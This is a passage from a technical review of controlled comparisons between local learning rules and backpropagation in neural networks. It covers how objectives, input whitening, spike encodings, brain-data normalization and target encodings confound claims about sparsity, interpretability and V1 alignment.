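= [score(new rule, new objective) − score(backpropagation, new objective)]
+ [score(backpropagation, new objective) − score(backpropagation, ordinary objective)].

Only the update rule changes in the first bracket, and only the objective changes in the second, provided the rest of the training setup is the same.

### How to backpropagate a layer's objective

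The control is simple for a method with a single loss. Forward-Forward has one loss for each layer. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write it for one positive and one negative example as

L = −log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻)),

where G is the layer's goodness, θ is the threshold and σ is the logistic function. The first term is large when a positive example has low goodness, and the second is large when a negative example has high goodness.

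In a network with three layers, the natural control is to add up the three losses and let derivatives flow through the whole network. The gradient for the first layer's weights is then

∂(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)/∂W₁ = ∂L₁/∂W₁ + ∂L₂/∂W₁ + ∂L₃/∂W₁.

The first term on the right is exactly the Forward-Forward update. Forward-Forward leaves out the other two terms, which measure how the first layer affects the layers above it. The third layer has nothing above it, so its update formula is the same in both networks. If the third layers still end up different, the layers below must have learned to give them different inputs.

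Published controls don't always take this form. Some apply goodness only to the last layer, and some compute one goodness for the whole network. Both choices change where the objective applies as well as how errors travel. For example, suppose two layers each have a threshold of 5, and on some positive image the first has a goodness of 10 and the second a goodness of 5. With separate losses, the second layer's estimated probability that the image is positive is σ(0) = 0.5, and the size of its update is proportional to the shortfall, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the two layers are pooled, the total goodness is 15 and the threshold is 10, so the estimate becomes σ(5) = 0.993 and the shortfall is only 0.007. The second layer then learns almost nothing from this image, because the first layer's goodness already lifts the total well above the threshold.

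### Three networks, one measure

Tosato and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They trained three networks ten times each on four datasets: a Forward-Forward network (FF); a network that learns the goodness objective by backpropagation (BP/FF); and an ordinary classifier that learns by backpropagation on cross-entropy (BP), the standard loss for choosing among classes. In the FF network, they found small groups of active units specific to a category, which they compare to ensembles of neurons in the sensory cortex.

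The table gives their Hoyer sparsity scores on MNIST, with the differences worked out below them.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.922 | 0.618 |
| BP/FF | 0.895 | 0.131 |
| BP | 0.315 | 0.225 |
| Whole gap (FF − BP) | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| Part due to the rule (FF − BP/FF) | 0.027 | 0.487 |
| Part due to the objective (BP/FF − BP) | 0.580 | −0.094 |

In the first layer, 0.580 of the 0.607 sparsity gap between FF and BP, or about 96%, appears without any local learning. A paper that compared only FF with BP could have reported that local learning nearly triples sparsity, even though almost all of the increase has another cause.

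The result is the opposite in the third layer, where BP/FF is less sparse than the ordinary classifier. Changing the objective alone therefore reduces sparsity there, and the update rule accounts for 124% of the gap. Tosato and colleagues conclude more generally that backpropagation on the same objective can also produce sparsity. On MNIST, this fits the first layer but not the third, a difference that averaging over the layers would have hidden.

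A wide untrained layer scores about 0.44. If the networks started near that value, training made the first layer of FF much sparser but made both layers of the ordinary classifier denser. In the third layer, the classifier's fall from 0.44 to 0.225 would account for more than half of the gap between FF and BP. The third layer of BP/FF is denser still, at 0.131, which is hard to explain as a failure to learn, since a layer that learned nothing should have stayed near 0.44.

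### Is the third-layer difference really due to the rule?

There is reason to doubt this, because BP/FF defines goodness for the network as a whole, while FF defines it for each layer. A layer in BP/FF therefore has no target of its own, so the layers can divide the work in ways that FF does not allow. The 0.487 figure reflects both this change in objective and the change in update rule. Summing separate layer losses, as described above, would keep the two changes apart.

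The learning rates and numbers of epochs also differed between the networks. In an appendix, Tosato and colleagues matched these settings and replaced the sum of squared activities with the plain sum of activities. The third layer of BP/FF then became much sparser. Backpropagation therefore appears able to produce a sparse third layer from a goodness objective, which weakens the case for crediting local learning with the sparsity of the deeper layers. But because the goodness function and the settings changed together, the result does not show which change made the layer sparser. Running the squared version with matched settings would separate the two effects.

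The first-layer result is more reliable evidence about the update rule. FF and BP/FF are so close in that layer that the rule could have a large effect only if some other difference between them happened to cancel it.

### What the word "objective" covers

The other part of the split, the 0.580 difference between BP/FF and BP, may not be due to goodness alone. Like FF, BP/FF also receives the label as part of the input image and normalizes activity between layers, while the ordinary classifier's images carried no label pixels. The control shows that a sparse first layer doesn't require the local rule, but it doesn't show which of the remaining changes is responsible.

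Even the definition of goodness combines several choices that could have been made differently. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) points out that neither the sum of squares nor the normalization between layers had a derivation, and that researchers had mostly searched for better forms of goodness by trial and error. It offers an account based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an activity pattern is under positive and negative data. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) departs much further from Hinton's version, giving each block of a convolutional network a small trainable classifier and a local cross-entropy loss. This method still belongs to the Forward-Forward family, but a BP/FF control built on squared activity would not share its objective.

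The best evidence on the separate effects of these choices is about accuracy. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) started from supervised Forward-Forward and changed it in steps until it resembled an ordinary classifier. All the networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. The table shows average test accuracy over at least three runs.

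| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward, local updates | 97.35% | 87.88% | 48.59% |
| Goodness at the last layer, backpropagation | 97.97% | 87.64% | 50.05% |
| The same, but comparing the right label with every wrong one | 98.10% | 89.12% | 53.27% |
| The same again, without normalization between layers | 98.13% | 88.23% | 49.52% |
| Ordinary classifier, backpropagation | 98.69% | 90.42% | 58.41% |

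On CIFAR-10, switching to backpropagation closes 1.46 percentage points of the full 9.82-point gap, or about 15%. On MNIST, the same switch closes 46% of a much smaller gap, and on FashionMNIST it slightly lowers accuracy. So the share of the gap one would attribute to the update rule depends heavily on the dataset, even with the same network and settings.

The third row is the most informative. Ordinary Forward-Forward compares the right label with one randomly chosen wrong label at a time. Gong and colleagues compared it with all of them at once, using the loss

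log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ − f⁺)) = −log [exp(f⁺)/(exp(f⁺) + Σ exp(fᵢ))],

where f⁺ is the goodness with the right label, fᵢ is the goodness with a wrong label, and the sums run over the wrong labels. To get from the left side to the right, write 1 as exp(f⁺)/exp(f⁺) and put everything over the common denominator. The right side is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with goodness values in place of the usual class scores.

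Like the ordinary classifier, this network therefore has a cross-entropy loss and learns by backpropagation. It is still 5.14 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, so more than half of the original gap comes from differences other than the update rule and the loss formula. These include the label in the input, the use of squared activity as a class score, and the normalization. Normalization doesn't seem to be the cause, since removing it lowered accuracy by another 3.75 points. None of these numbers measures interpretability, but they show that training objectives with the same loss formula can still differ in ways that strongly affect the results.

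Tosato and colleagues also included an ordinary classifier with an L1 penalty. Its sparsity score alone would be weak evidence on this question, because strengthening the penalty can raise the score to almost any level.

### The missing fourth network

Tosato and colleagues trained three of the four combinations of update rule and objective, leaving out the local rule with cross-entropy. Their results therefore can't show whether the rule has the same effect under both objectives. A rule that adds almost nothing to the first layer's sparsity under goodness might add a good deal under cross-entropy, where sparsity starts out much lower.

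The way the gap is split can also depend on which change is made first. Suppose the missing network scored 0.615 in the first layer, an invented number. Starting from BP at 0.315, changing the rule first would add 0.300, and then changing the objective would add 0.307. The rule would seem to account for about half of the gap, although it accounts for only 4% when the objective changes first. Both splits would be valid because the rule and the objective would have overlapping effects, which no single percentage could describe. With three networks, only one split can be calculated, so it can look more definite than it is.

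Gong and colleagues built the missing kind of network, which they call Mono-Forward, to study accuracy. Each layer has its own matrix M, which turns the layer's activities a into one score for each class, g = aᵀM. The layer and its matrix learn from the cross-entropy loss on these scores, and no derivative passes to the layer below. The method uses no negative examples and puts no labels in the input. Mono-Forward was more accurate than the original Forward-Forward on both fully connected and convolutional networks. On one newer architecture, it also beat backpropagation on a set of medical images. Local learning evidently works considerably better with a different objective, so a Forward-Forward result, whether good or poor, should be treated as weak evidence about local rules in general.

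A Mono-Forward-type network would be a fairly good candidate for the fourth position, since the ordinary classifier in Tosato and colleagues' comparison also had no label pixels. The match would be imperfect because every layer in Mono-Forward must make the classes easy to read off directly, while the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier only need to be useful to the next layer. A comparison meant to isolate the update rule should give the backpropagation network a classifier at every layer too.

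### Why goodness can make activity sparse

The first-layer result would be easier to trust if there were a reason for goodness to produce sparse activity under any update rule. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* gives a partial reason. Hoyer's sparsity score rises as L1/L2 falls, so a small weight update makes activity sparser when the percentage change in L1 is less than that in L2, counting decreases as negative.

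When gradient descent lowers the goodness of a whole batch, the activity of each active unit on a given image drops by an amount that depends on how active the unit is on all the images in the batch, with similar images counting for more. If the drop were proportional to the unit's activity on that one image, L1 and L2 would shrink by the same factor and sparsity would not change. But a unit that is weakly active on this image may be strongly active on others, and then it loses a larger share of its activity. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each of two units with activities 3 and 1 lowers L1/L2 from 1.26 to 1.18 and raises Hoyer's score from 0.36 to 0.57.

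The theory turns this into an exact condition on each image. In a randomly initialized layer of 128 units, 59,993 of the 60,000 MNIST training images met it. The proportion was smaller with small batches, perhaps because averaging over many images makes the drop more even across units. It also declined during training, as more units had already become inactive and could not become sparser.

But Forward-Forward also raises the goodness of positive examples, which has the reverse effect, so an image that would become sparser when goodness is lowered would become denser when it is raised. The net effect depends on how the positive and negative batches differ. The theory has a second condition for this case, but it does not explain why most real images should meet that condition. Part of the difficulty is that the positive and negative versions of an image can differ in only two label pixels,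 so the raising and lowering updates largely cancel.

The same algebra implies that using Hinton's opposite definition, which flips the sign of goodness, reverses a given update, so an image that would have become sparser becomes denser. A control with the opposite sign would therefore not have the same objective.

The proof also assumes a very wide layer, very small steps, inputs of equal length and units without biases. It uses the plain difference in goodness as the loss, whereas the usual logistic loss gives less weight to examples as the layer classifies them more confidently. The lack of biases is the most troublesome assumption because biases matter in the trained networks.

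### Similar sparsity from different parameters

Tosato and colleagues found that FF and BP/FF reach similar sparsity by different means: negative biases in one case and the weights in the other. A rectified unit is active when

w · x + b > 0,

where w is its list of weights, x is its input and b is its bias. With a bias of zero, the unit fires for any input less than 90 degrees from its weight vector. Making the input brighter or dimmer changes how strongly the unit fires but never whether it fires. The unit can still be silent most of the time if its weights are mostly negative, since pixel values and rectified activities are never negative.

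A negative bias keeps a unit inactive until the input matches its weights well enough. Making the same image brighter may be enough to activate it. Where normalization fixes the length of the input, brightness no longer matters, and the bias sets how small the angle between input and weights must be for the unit to activate. Such a unit could detect one pattern more narrowly and perhaps be easier to describe, depending on what the pattern looks like.

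Two layers with Hoyer scores of 0.922 and 0.895 can therefore contain units that respond to inputs in different ways. The control shows that backpropagation can match the sparsity of the first layer. Showing that it can also match the readability of the units would require a selectivity score or a test with people on all three networks. Setting every bias to zero and measuring sparsity again would show directly how much of each network's sparsity comes from its biases.

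### When a local rule gives the same update

For some networks, the result of the same-objective control can be derived mathematically. In *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) studied methods that learn by contrasting pairs of examples, such as two altered copies of one image versus two different images. They proved that, under certain conditions, a layer's local update is identical to the one backpropagation would compute from the same loss at the last layer.

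The conditions are strict. The network must be linear, with no activation functions, and every weight matrix must be square and orthonormal, so that it can rotate or reflect activity but not stretch it. In the simplest case, goodness is the squared length of a layer's activity, as in Forward-Forward. Rotation and reflection preserve length, so the last layer has the same goodness as every layer below it. A change in the first layer's activity therefore affects the last layer's goodness exactly as it affects the first layer's own, and backpropagating from the last layer gives the first layer the same gradient as its own goodness does.

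The proof requires the matrices to be orthonormal at the time of the update, and the update usually leaves them no longer orthonormal. Wu, Delrocq and colleagues could not extend the proof to linear networks with normalization between layers, which Forward-Forward needs, and it does not hold for nonlinear networks. In a simulated six-layer linear network, the two updates pointed in exactly the same direction. They diverged as the researchers removed the conditions one by one, and they diverged more in the earlier layers.

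This makes the result of Tosato and colleagues look slightly odd, since their FF and BP/FF networks are similarly sparse in the first layer but not in the third. But two updates can point in different directions and still both make activity sparse, and differences between the networks' earlier layers accumulate and affect the deeper ones. How closely a local rule imitates backpropagation is therefore a poor guide to whether it will produce equally sparse units, and probably to whether those units will be equally readable.

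A theoretical argument also suggests that locality matters more in deep layers. Wu, Liu and Chen analyse Forward-Forward in residual networks, where each layer adds a small change to the activity it receives. They argue that local updates make the activity patterns for different inputs increasingly alike with depth, while backpropagation keeps the error signals in different layers diverse. They describe the sparse activity that Tosato and colleagues found as consistent with this. The connection seems weak, because the first layer of BP/FF was almost as sparse without local updates. Also, if all inputs produced nearly the same activity, a layer could not have separate groups of units for separate categories, however sparse it was. The argument could still apply partially to deeper layers, in which case a high sparsity score for the third layer of FF might partly reflect a loss of distinctions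 between images.

Wu, Liu and Chen also separate local learning from simultaneous training. In Forward-Forward, all layers learn at once, so each layer's input keeps changing while it learns, which can leave the layer short of the best solution to its own objective. Training one layer at a time, with those below it frozen, keeps the learning local but stops the input from changing. If the third layer's sparsity changed under this schedule, simultaneous training would be part of the cause, and attributing the whole difference to the absence of a backward pass would be misleading.

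A good local method can perform very close to the same-objective control. Wu, Delrocq and colleagues developed CLAPP++, in which each layer learns to match two altered copies of an image and to tell them from other images. They trained a convolutional network with it and, as a control, trained the same network by backpropagation on the last layer's version of the loss. They then froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to its activity. On CIFAR-10, the local network reached 80.51% accuracy and the control 80.49%. The control was ahead on two harder datasets, by 80.36% to 78.66% on STL-10 and by 37.55% to 36.63% on Tiny ImageNet.

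These pairs of networks would be good for testing whether the rule affects interpretability, since a difference in accuracy could not explain any effect, at least on CIFAR-10. Networks with equal accuracy can still differ in interpretability, as the rotated version of AlexNet showed.

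## Matching how inputs and targets are encoded

Two networks with the same objective and update rule can still develop very different units if they receive the same images in different forms. Researchers rescale pixels, remove the correlations between them, convert them to spikes, write labels into them, or replace them with another network's output. Targets can also be encoded in several ways. New learning rules often come with their own encodings, usually for good practical reasons.

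Input encoding affects interpretability most directly in the first layer. A first-layer unit has one weight for each input value, so researchers often display its weights as a small image and judge by eye whether the unit detects an edge, a colour or nothing recognizable. That image depends heavily on the statistics of the inputs.

### What whitening leaves for a rule to learn

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Whitening removes this correlation and gives the inputs equal variance in every direction. The most common version for images, zero-phase whitening (ZCA), keeps the result as close as possible to the original. It multiplies each centred input by

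W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ,

where the columns of U are the principal components of the inputs, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant that limits how much the weakest directions, which are often noise, are amplified.

If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, one principal component is the direction in which both pixels brighten together, with a variance (eigenvalue) of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The other is the direction in which one pixel brightens as the other darkens, with a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

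For a linear unit with weights w, the Hebbian update averages to ηCw, where C is the covariance matrix. Each update therefore multiplies the part of w along the shared direction by 1 + 1.9η, and the part along the difference by 1 + 0.1η. With η = 0.1, twenty updates multiply the first part by 32 and the second by only 1.2. Oja's decay term doesn't change which direction dominates, so the unit ends up measuring average brightness.

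Whitening the pixels with ε = 0 replaces each pixel's value with 1.94 times its old value minus 1.22 times its neighbour's old value. The covariance matrix becomes the identity, so the average Hebbian update is ηw, which lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction.

After whitening, only higher-order statistics can guide learning. For example, whitened points might form a round cloud, or they might all lie on two lines that cross at right angles. Both have the same covariance, so a linear Hebbian rule cannot distinguish them, but a rule with a suitable nonlinearity or competition between units can find the lines. Edges in natural images create this kind of structure, which is why whitening tends to steer such rules towards edge detectors.

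Whitening also does some of the edge detection. A unit that copies the first whitened pixel has weights of (1, 0) on its inputs, but its effective weights on the original pixels are (1.94, −1.22), which form a tiny edge detector. Weights on whitened pixels therefore can't be compared directly with weights on raw pixels. Multiplying the weights on whitened pixels by W puts both sets in terms of the original image.

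### One Hebbian rule, two kinds of filter

Bahroun and Soltoggio (2017), in *Online Representation Learning with Single and Multi-layer Hebbian Networks for Image Classification*, trained a network on patches of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its input weights follow a Hebbian rule, and an anti-Hebbian rule strengthens inhibition between units that are active together. The two rules together try to give similar outputs to similar inputs while keeping all outputs non-negative:

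minimize ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖² with Y ≥ 0,

where the columns of X are the input patches and the columns of Y are the network's responses to them.

Bahroun and Soltoggio's network learned blurred filters when trained on raw images. These filters spread over the whole patch and were only slightly sensitive to edges. With whitened images, the network learned sharp, localized filters resembling Gabor filters. Whitening also made a classifier trained on the network's output more accurate at every combination of filter size and network size they tried. The learning rule was the same in both cases, so a paper that showed only the sharp filters and credited them to Hebbian learning would have failed to mention that whitening was also necessary.

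Bahroun and Soltoggio's evidence about the filters' appearance is informal, because they judged a sample by eye. They also did not train the same network by backpropagation. They did compare its accuracy with that of k-means, a simple clustering method that is not meant to be biologically realistic. The Hebbian network reached 79.58% with 4,000 units and k-means reached 79.60% with 4,000 clusters, so the Hebbian rule was not needed to reach that accuracy.

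Luther and Seung (2022) test whitening's contribution more strictly in *Stacked unsupervised learning with a network architecture found by supervised meta-learning*. Their network learns one layer at a time, with no error passing between layers. They measured how often its output put handwritten digits into the wrong cluster. Each time they removed a component, they searched again for the best settings instead of reusing those chosen for the full network.

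| Network or input | Clustering error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels, no network | 46.2% |
| Whitened pixels, no network | 50.0% |
| Full network | 2.1% |
| Full network without whitening | 4.0% |
| Full network without rescaling of activity | 4.1% |
| Full network without either | 9.7% |
| Full network with random filters in place of learned ones | 29.4% |

Whitened pixels are slightly worse than raw ones when used directly, but leaving out whitening nearly doubles the full network's error, so whitening's value depends on what follows it. It also interacts with rescaling. Removing both adds 7.6 points of error, while removing only one adds 1.9 or 2.0. Luther and Seung have no theoretical explanation for why whitening helps the network despite making the input worse. These numbers don't measure how readable the units are, but very few studies of local learning score the raw encoding at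 all.

Whitening also doesn't help every method. Earlier work found that it helped k-means and several kinds of neural network, but Krizhevsky and Hinton found that whitening images didn't improve classification with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of unsupervised network.

### Turning pixels into spikes

Spiking networks need another conversion, because their neurons receive pulses and not numbers. One method is latency coding, in which larger values produce earlier spikes:

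t = T(1 − x),

where x is the input value, scaled between 0 and 1, and T is how long the network sees the image. With T = 1, a bright pixel of 0.9 fires at time 0.1 and a dark one of 0.2 at time 0.8.

On raw images, the spikes that arrive just before a neuron fires mostly come from bright pixels, so neurons trained with STDP learn patches of uniform light colour. Researchers usually avoid this with on-centre/off-centre coding, which compares each small region with its surroundings and sends positive and negative differences through separate channels. This filter already extracts edges, so if the neurons become edge detectors, STDP may have contributed little.

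In *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening*, Falez, Tirilly and Bilasco (2020) replaced the on-centre/off-centre filter with whitening and kept the STDP rule. With on-centre/off-centre coding, even in colour, the network learned almost only oriented edges. With whitening it also learned oriented colour patterns, and its learned filters looked much more like those of ordinary networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.27% to 57.66% with 64 filters, and from 56.93% to 63.37% with 1,024.

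The filter pictures aren't a perfectly controlled comparison because the two networks had different target firing times, 0.90 and 0.97, and Falez and colleagues explain that this setting affects what kind of filter a neuron learns. The change of encoding is still the more likely reason for the colour patterns, since on-centre/off-centre coding processes each colour channel separately and discards much of the information about how colours combine.

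Two papers that both report whitened inputs may also have given their networks quite different images. With 256 filters, an approximate version of whitening gave 63.72% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 54.62% at ε = 0.0001. This 9.1-point difference is about as large as the gain from whitening itself with 64 filters. Luther and Seung use another version, which shrinks the strongest directions and leaves the weak ones unchanged.

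Other spike codes add noise. In a rate code, a pixel of 0.5 might fire with probability 0.5 at each of ten time steps. That gives five spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the same image produces a different input each time. Input noise can change what a network learns under any training rule. A backpropagation baseline trained on clean pixels therefore differs from the spiking network in both its input noise and its learning rule.

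### Backpropagation does some whitening by itself

Giving a local rule whitened images and backpropagation raw ones may be less unfair to backpropagation in the first layer than it looks. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) measures how strongly the first-layer filters of convolutional networks respond to each principal component of small image patches, which it calls an energy profile. Networks with different random initializations had nearly identical profiles, with a correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and two different architectures had a correlation of 0.87. The profiles of trained and untrained networks were almost unrelated.

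Two further experiments count against the idea that object recognition needs these filters. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights barely changed the accuracy of deep networks. Networks trained on random labels developed almost the same profile as networks trained on real labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

Chowers and Weiss then derived the profile for a simplified linear network whose labels are uncorrelated with the individual principal components. After t steps of gradient descent, and apart from the small remains of the initial weights, its sensitivity to a component with variance v is proportional to

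[1 − (1 − ηv)^t]/√v.

In the two-pixel example with η = 0.1, the formula gives a sensitivity to the shared direction that is 4.4 times the sensitivity to the difference after one step. The two sensitivities are about equal after 25 steps. In the limit of long training, the sensitivity to the difference is 4.4 times the sensitivity to the shared direction, exactly as in whitening. A linear Hebbian unit trained on the same pixels would only have kept growing more sensitive to brightness.

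The first layers of real networks only partly whiten their inputs. They reduced the correlation between points ten pixels apart from more than 0.5 to about 0.2, whereas full whitening would reduce it to zero. The formula's profiles correlated at 0.9 or more with those of ordinary nonlinear networks, although the researchers chose t to get the best fit. The most convincing evidence is that when Chowers and Weiss amplified one component in every image, the learned profile changed as the formula predicted.

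A backpropagation network can partly make up for raw inputs by learning to whiten them, while a simple Hebbian network can't. The choice of encoding should therefore matter more for the Hebbian network, at least in the first layer, and the apparent effect of the learning rule should depend on that choice. How long the backpropagation baseline trained also matters, because it learns to whiten gradually.

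However, the energy profile does not describe individual units. Mixing the filters with a rotation leaves the profile unchanged, so a set of clean edge detectors and a set of unrecognizable mixtures of them can have the same profile. Chowers and Weiss explain which patterns the first layer as a whole responds to, but not why individual filters are interpretable.

### Inputs that already contain the answer

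Some encodings carry information that a network would otherwise have to learn. Supervised Forward-Forward writes the label into the image, as already described. Pretrained embeddings, the activities that another trained network produces for an image, carry such information less obviously. Tang and colleagues used embeddings from CLIP, a model trained by backpropagation to match images with captions, as inputs for their group-contrastive method. A unit trained on these embeddings can become selective for dogs just by copying an input that CLIP's training had already made selective for dogs.

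The raw-input baseline is therefore needed here too. If the embedding's coordinates score 0.5 and the new network's units score 0.55, the new rule accounts for at most 0.05 of the score. Crediting the rule with even that much requires a comparison with backpropagation on the same embeddings.

### Image size and the V1 studies

An image's resolution is also part of its encoding, and it can differ between training and evaluation. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the comparison with human visual cortex mentioned at the start, illustrates how much trouble this can cause. Its author, Nils Leutenegger, has since traced the main result to other choices in the analysis.

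The study used four learning rules to train networks with the same small convolutional architecture: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP. Training used 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 pixels wide, and five random seeds per rule. The networks then processed 720 photographs of objects, resized to 224 pixels, that three people had viewed in a brain scanner.

Leutenegger compared networks with brains using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For every pair of photographs, this method measures how different the network's two activity patterns are, usually as one minus their correlation. It does the same for the patterns in a brain area and then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. A network scores well if the pairs of photographs that produce similar patterns in the network also produce similar patterns in the brain area.

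| Network | Score for V1 at 224 pixels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | 10.0% |
| STDP | 0.027 | 57.4% |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 75.0% |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 38.8% |

The untrained network scored 0.031 higher than backpropagation, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.043. All of these scores are low. Comparing the photographs only by their average brightness gives 0.054, as good as the best network.

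Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, then showed the photographs to the same kind of trained networks at six sizes. At 32 pixels, the training size, the untrained network and the backpropagation network did not differ (gap −0.001, interval −0.011 to 0.009). The gap grew steadily in the untrained network's favor, reaching 0.030 at 224 pixels. Most of the change came from the backpropagation network, whose score fell from 0.046 to 0.023, while the untrained network's rose from 0.045 to 0.053.

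A higher-resolution image holds more detail, and each filter covers a smaller part of it. A filter three pixels wide spans about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel image but 1.3% of a 224-pixel one. To separate these effects, Leutenegger shrank every photograph to 32 pixels and then enlarged it again, which increases the size without restoring the detail. The gap at 224 pixels was still 0.035, so the extra detail did not cause it. A simple mismatch with the training size didn't explain it either, because two other networks trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution.

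### What produced the untrained network's lead

A third analysis, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), traced most of the lead to how the earlier studies normalized the brain data. Each person saw all 720 photographs in a single scanning session, but the studies normalized using the average over all twelve sessions. This left every brain pattern with a component common to the whole session.

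A shared component can badly distort a correlation. If two photographs produce the patterns (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) across three points in the brain, their correlation is −1, so they are as different as this measure allows. Adding the same background pattern, (10, 0, −10), to both gives (11, 0, −11) and (9, 0, −9), which have a correlation of +1 and are therefore identical by this measure. In real, noisy data, the remaining differences mostly reflect how strongly each photograph activates the area overall.

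Activity in the untrained network had a similar shared component, larger than the one in the backpropagation network, which raised its score. Removing the session average from the brain data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Standardizing the network's units instead put backpropagation ahead by 0.011 and removed nearly all of the resolution effect. Leutenegger then predicted that leaving the shared component in a second dataset, with eight people, would create the same false lead. As predicted, the untrained network led by 0.116 in the unnormalized data and trailed by 0.012 after the standard normalization.

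A different method, ridge regression, gave the same ranking in both datasets. It predicts the response at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of network features, and its constant term absorbs any shared background. Backpropagation beat the untrained network at every level of spatial detail, and in the first dataset it also beat the other three learning rules. But a set of simple brightness and contrast measurements beat all the networks, so V1 in these data is a poor place to look for differences between learning rules.

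The untrained network still leads in the first dataset under Euclidean distance, which a shared background can't affect. It doesn't lead in the second dataset, and Leutenegger has no explanation for its lead in the first.

### The claim that backpropagation erodes V1 alignment most

The same problems affected a claim that directly favoured local learning. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) followed the networks through 40 epochs and reported that those trained with backpropagation lost 90% of their match with V1 in the first epoch, compared with 25% for predictive coding and 31% for STDP. It attributed the difference to global error signals reshaping early layers more strongly than local ones.

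These results were all measured at 224 pixels. At 32 pixels, the resolution the networks were trained on, the backpropagation network recovered by the end of training, finishing 0.001 above its starting score. Predictive coding and feedback alignment did not recover, and finished 0.025 and 0.021 below their starting scores. The ranking at 32 pixels is therefore roughly the reverse of the original claim.

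A programming error also made the predictive-coding and STDP networks normalize their activity separately for each batch of test images, while the other networks used averages stored during training. This hid the kind of drift the study was trying to measure. After the correction, predictive coding lost 0.040 at 224 pixels and backpropagation lost 0.031. Leutenegger now states that the central finding is not supported. The experiment was also a weak test of predictive coding, because training had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and had not updated the third layer.

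Even a correct result of this kind would measure resemblance to a brain, not interpretability. RSA with Euclidean distance gives exactly the same score after any rotation of a network's units, because rotation preserves the distances between patterns. The score would therefore not have changed under the rotation of AlexNet described earlier, even though that rotation removed 80% of the network's unique concept detectors. Each point in a brain scan also averages over a very large number of neurons, so a good match provides little evidence about whether single units are readable. An interpretability score can still depend on image size in the same way, because enlarging a photograph changes how much of it falls within each unit's receptive field.

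### How the targets are written

How targets are encoded can matter as much as how inputs are encoded. The clearest example comes from research on grid cells, which are among the easiest neurons to interpret. These cells, found near the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal reaches any of a set of evenly spaced places that form a triangular lattice. Several groups used backpropagation to train recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its movements, a task called path integration, and found units with similar lattices.

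An animal's position can be encoded in different ways as a network's training target. The target might be two coordinates, or the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one location. A place cell's response might be a Gaussian bump, or a bump with an inhibitory ring, made by subtracting a wider Gaussian from a narrower one.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained many such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed lattices. Targets encoded as coordinates or simple Gaussian bumps did not produce lattices, and bumps with an inhibitory ring produced them only at some widths. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the lattices came more from the researchers' choice of target than from path integration, and objected that recordings of real place cells give little support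 for such rings.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had reported some of the original lattices, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce lattices, and that the new simulations agreed with it. On this view, the effect appears reliably when its conditions hold.

The theory resembles the two-pixel example, but applied to outputs. If place cells cover a room evenly, the principal components of their activity are waves across the room. For simple Gaussian bumps of width σ, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to e^(−u), where u = σ²k²/2. This is greatest at u = 0, so the broadest waves dominate. Subtracting a second Gaussian with the same volume and twice the variance changes the strength to

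e^(−u) − e^(−2u),

which is zero at u = 0 and greatest at u = ln 2. The dominant waves then have a length of 2π/k, or about 5.3σ. For place cells with σ = 12 cm, that is 64 cm. Three such waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a triangular lattice, and the theory shows that networks whose units can't have negative activity favour this combination. Doubling σ would double the spacing.

Both sides therefore accept that the target encoding affects whether lattices appear. They disagree about whether the successful encoding is a reasonable model of the brain. Later work suggests that grid cells can also emerge without it. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues themselves obtained them in 2023 from a self-supervised objective with no place-cell targets. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, concludes that optimizing an efficient code for position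 that also supports path integration is enough to produce them.

A difference in how targets are encoded can be mistaken for an effect of the learning rule. Suppose one group trains a network with a local rule on place-cell targets with center-surround tuning and compares it with a backpropagation network trained on coordinates. Only the first network would be likely to develop lattices, so local learning would seem to produce more interpretable units, even though backpropagation also produces lattices when given the same place-cell targets.

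Milder versions of this can occur in classifiers. A network trained to label 120 breeds of dog has to separate terriers from spaniels to classify them correctly, while a network trained to label them all "dog" does not. If the two networks also differ in learning rule, the labels alone could still explain a difference in how specific their units are.

### Crossing every encoding with every rule

The control is to train each learning rule on each encoding and to score the encodings themselves. Suppose a local rule normally uses whitened images, backpropagation normally uses raw ones, and the interpretability measure is the average selectivity of first-layer units. The numbers in this table are invented.

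| Input | The input values themselves | Untrained units | Local rule | Backpropagation |
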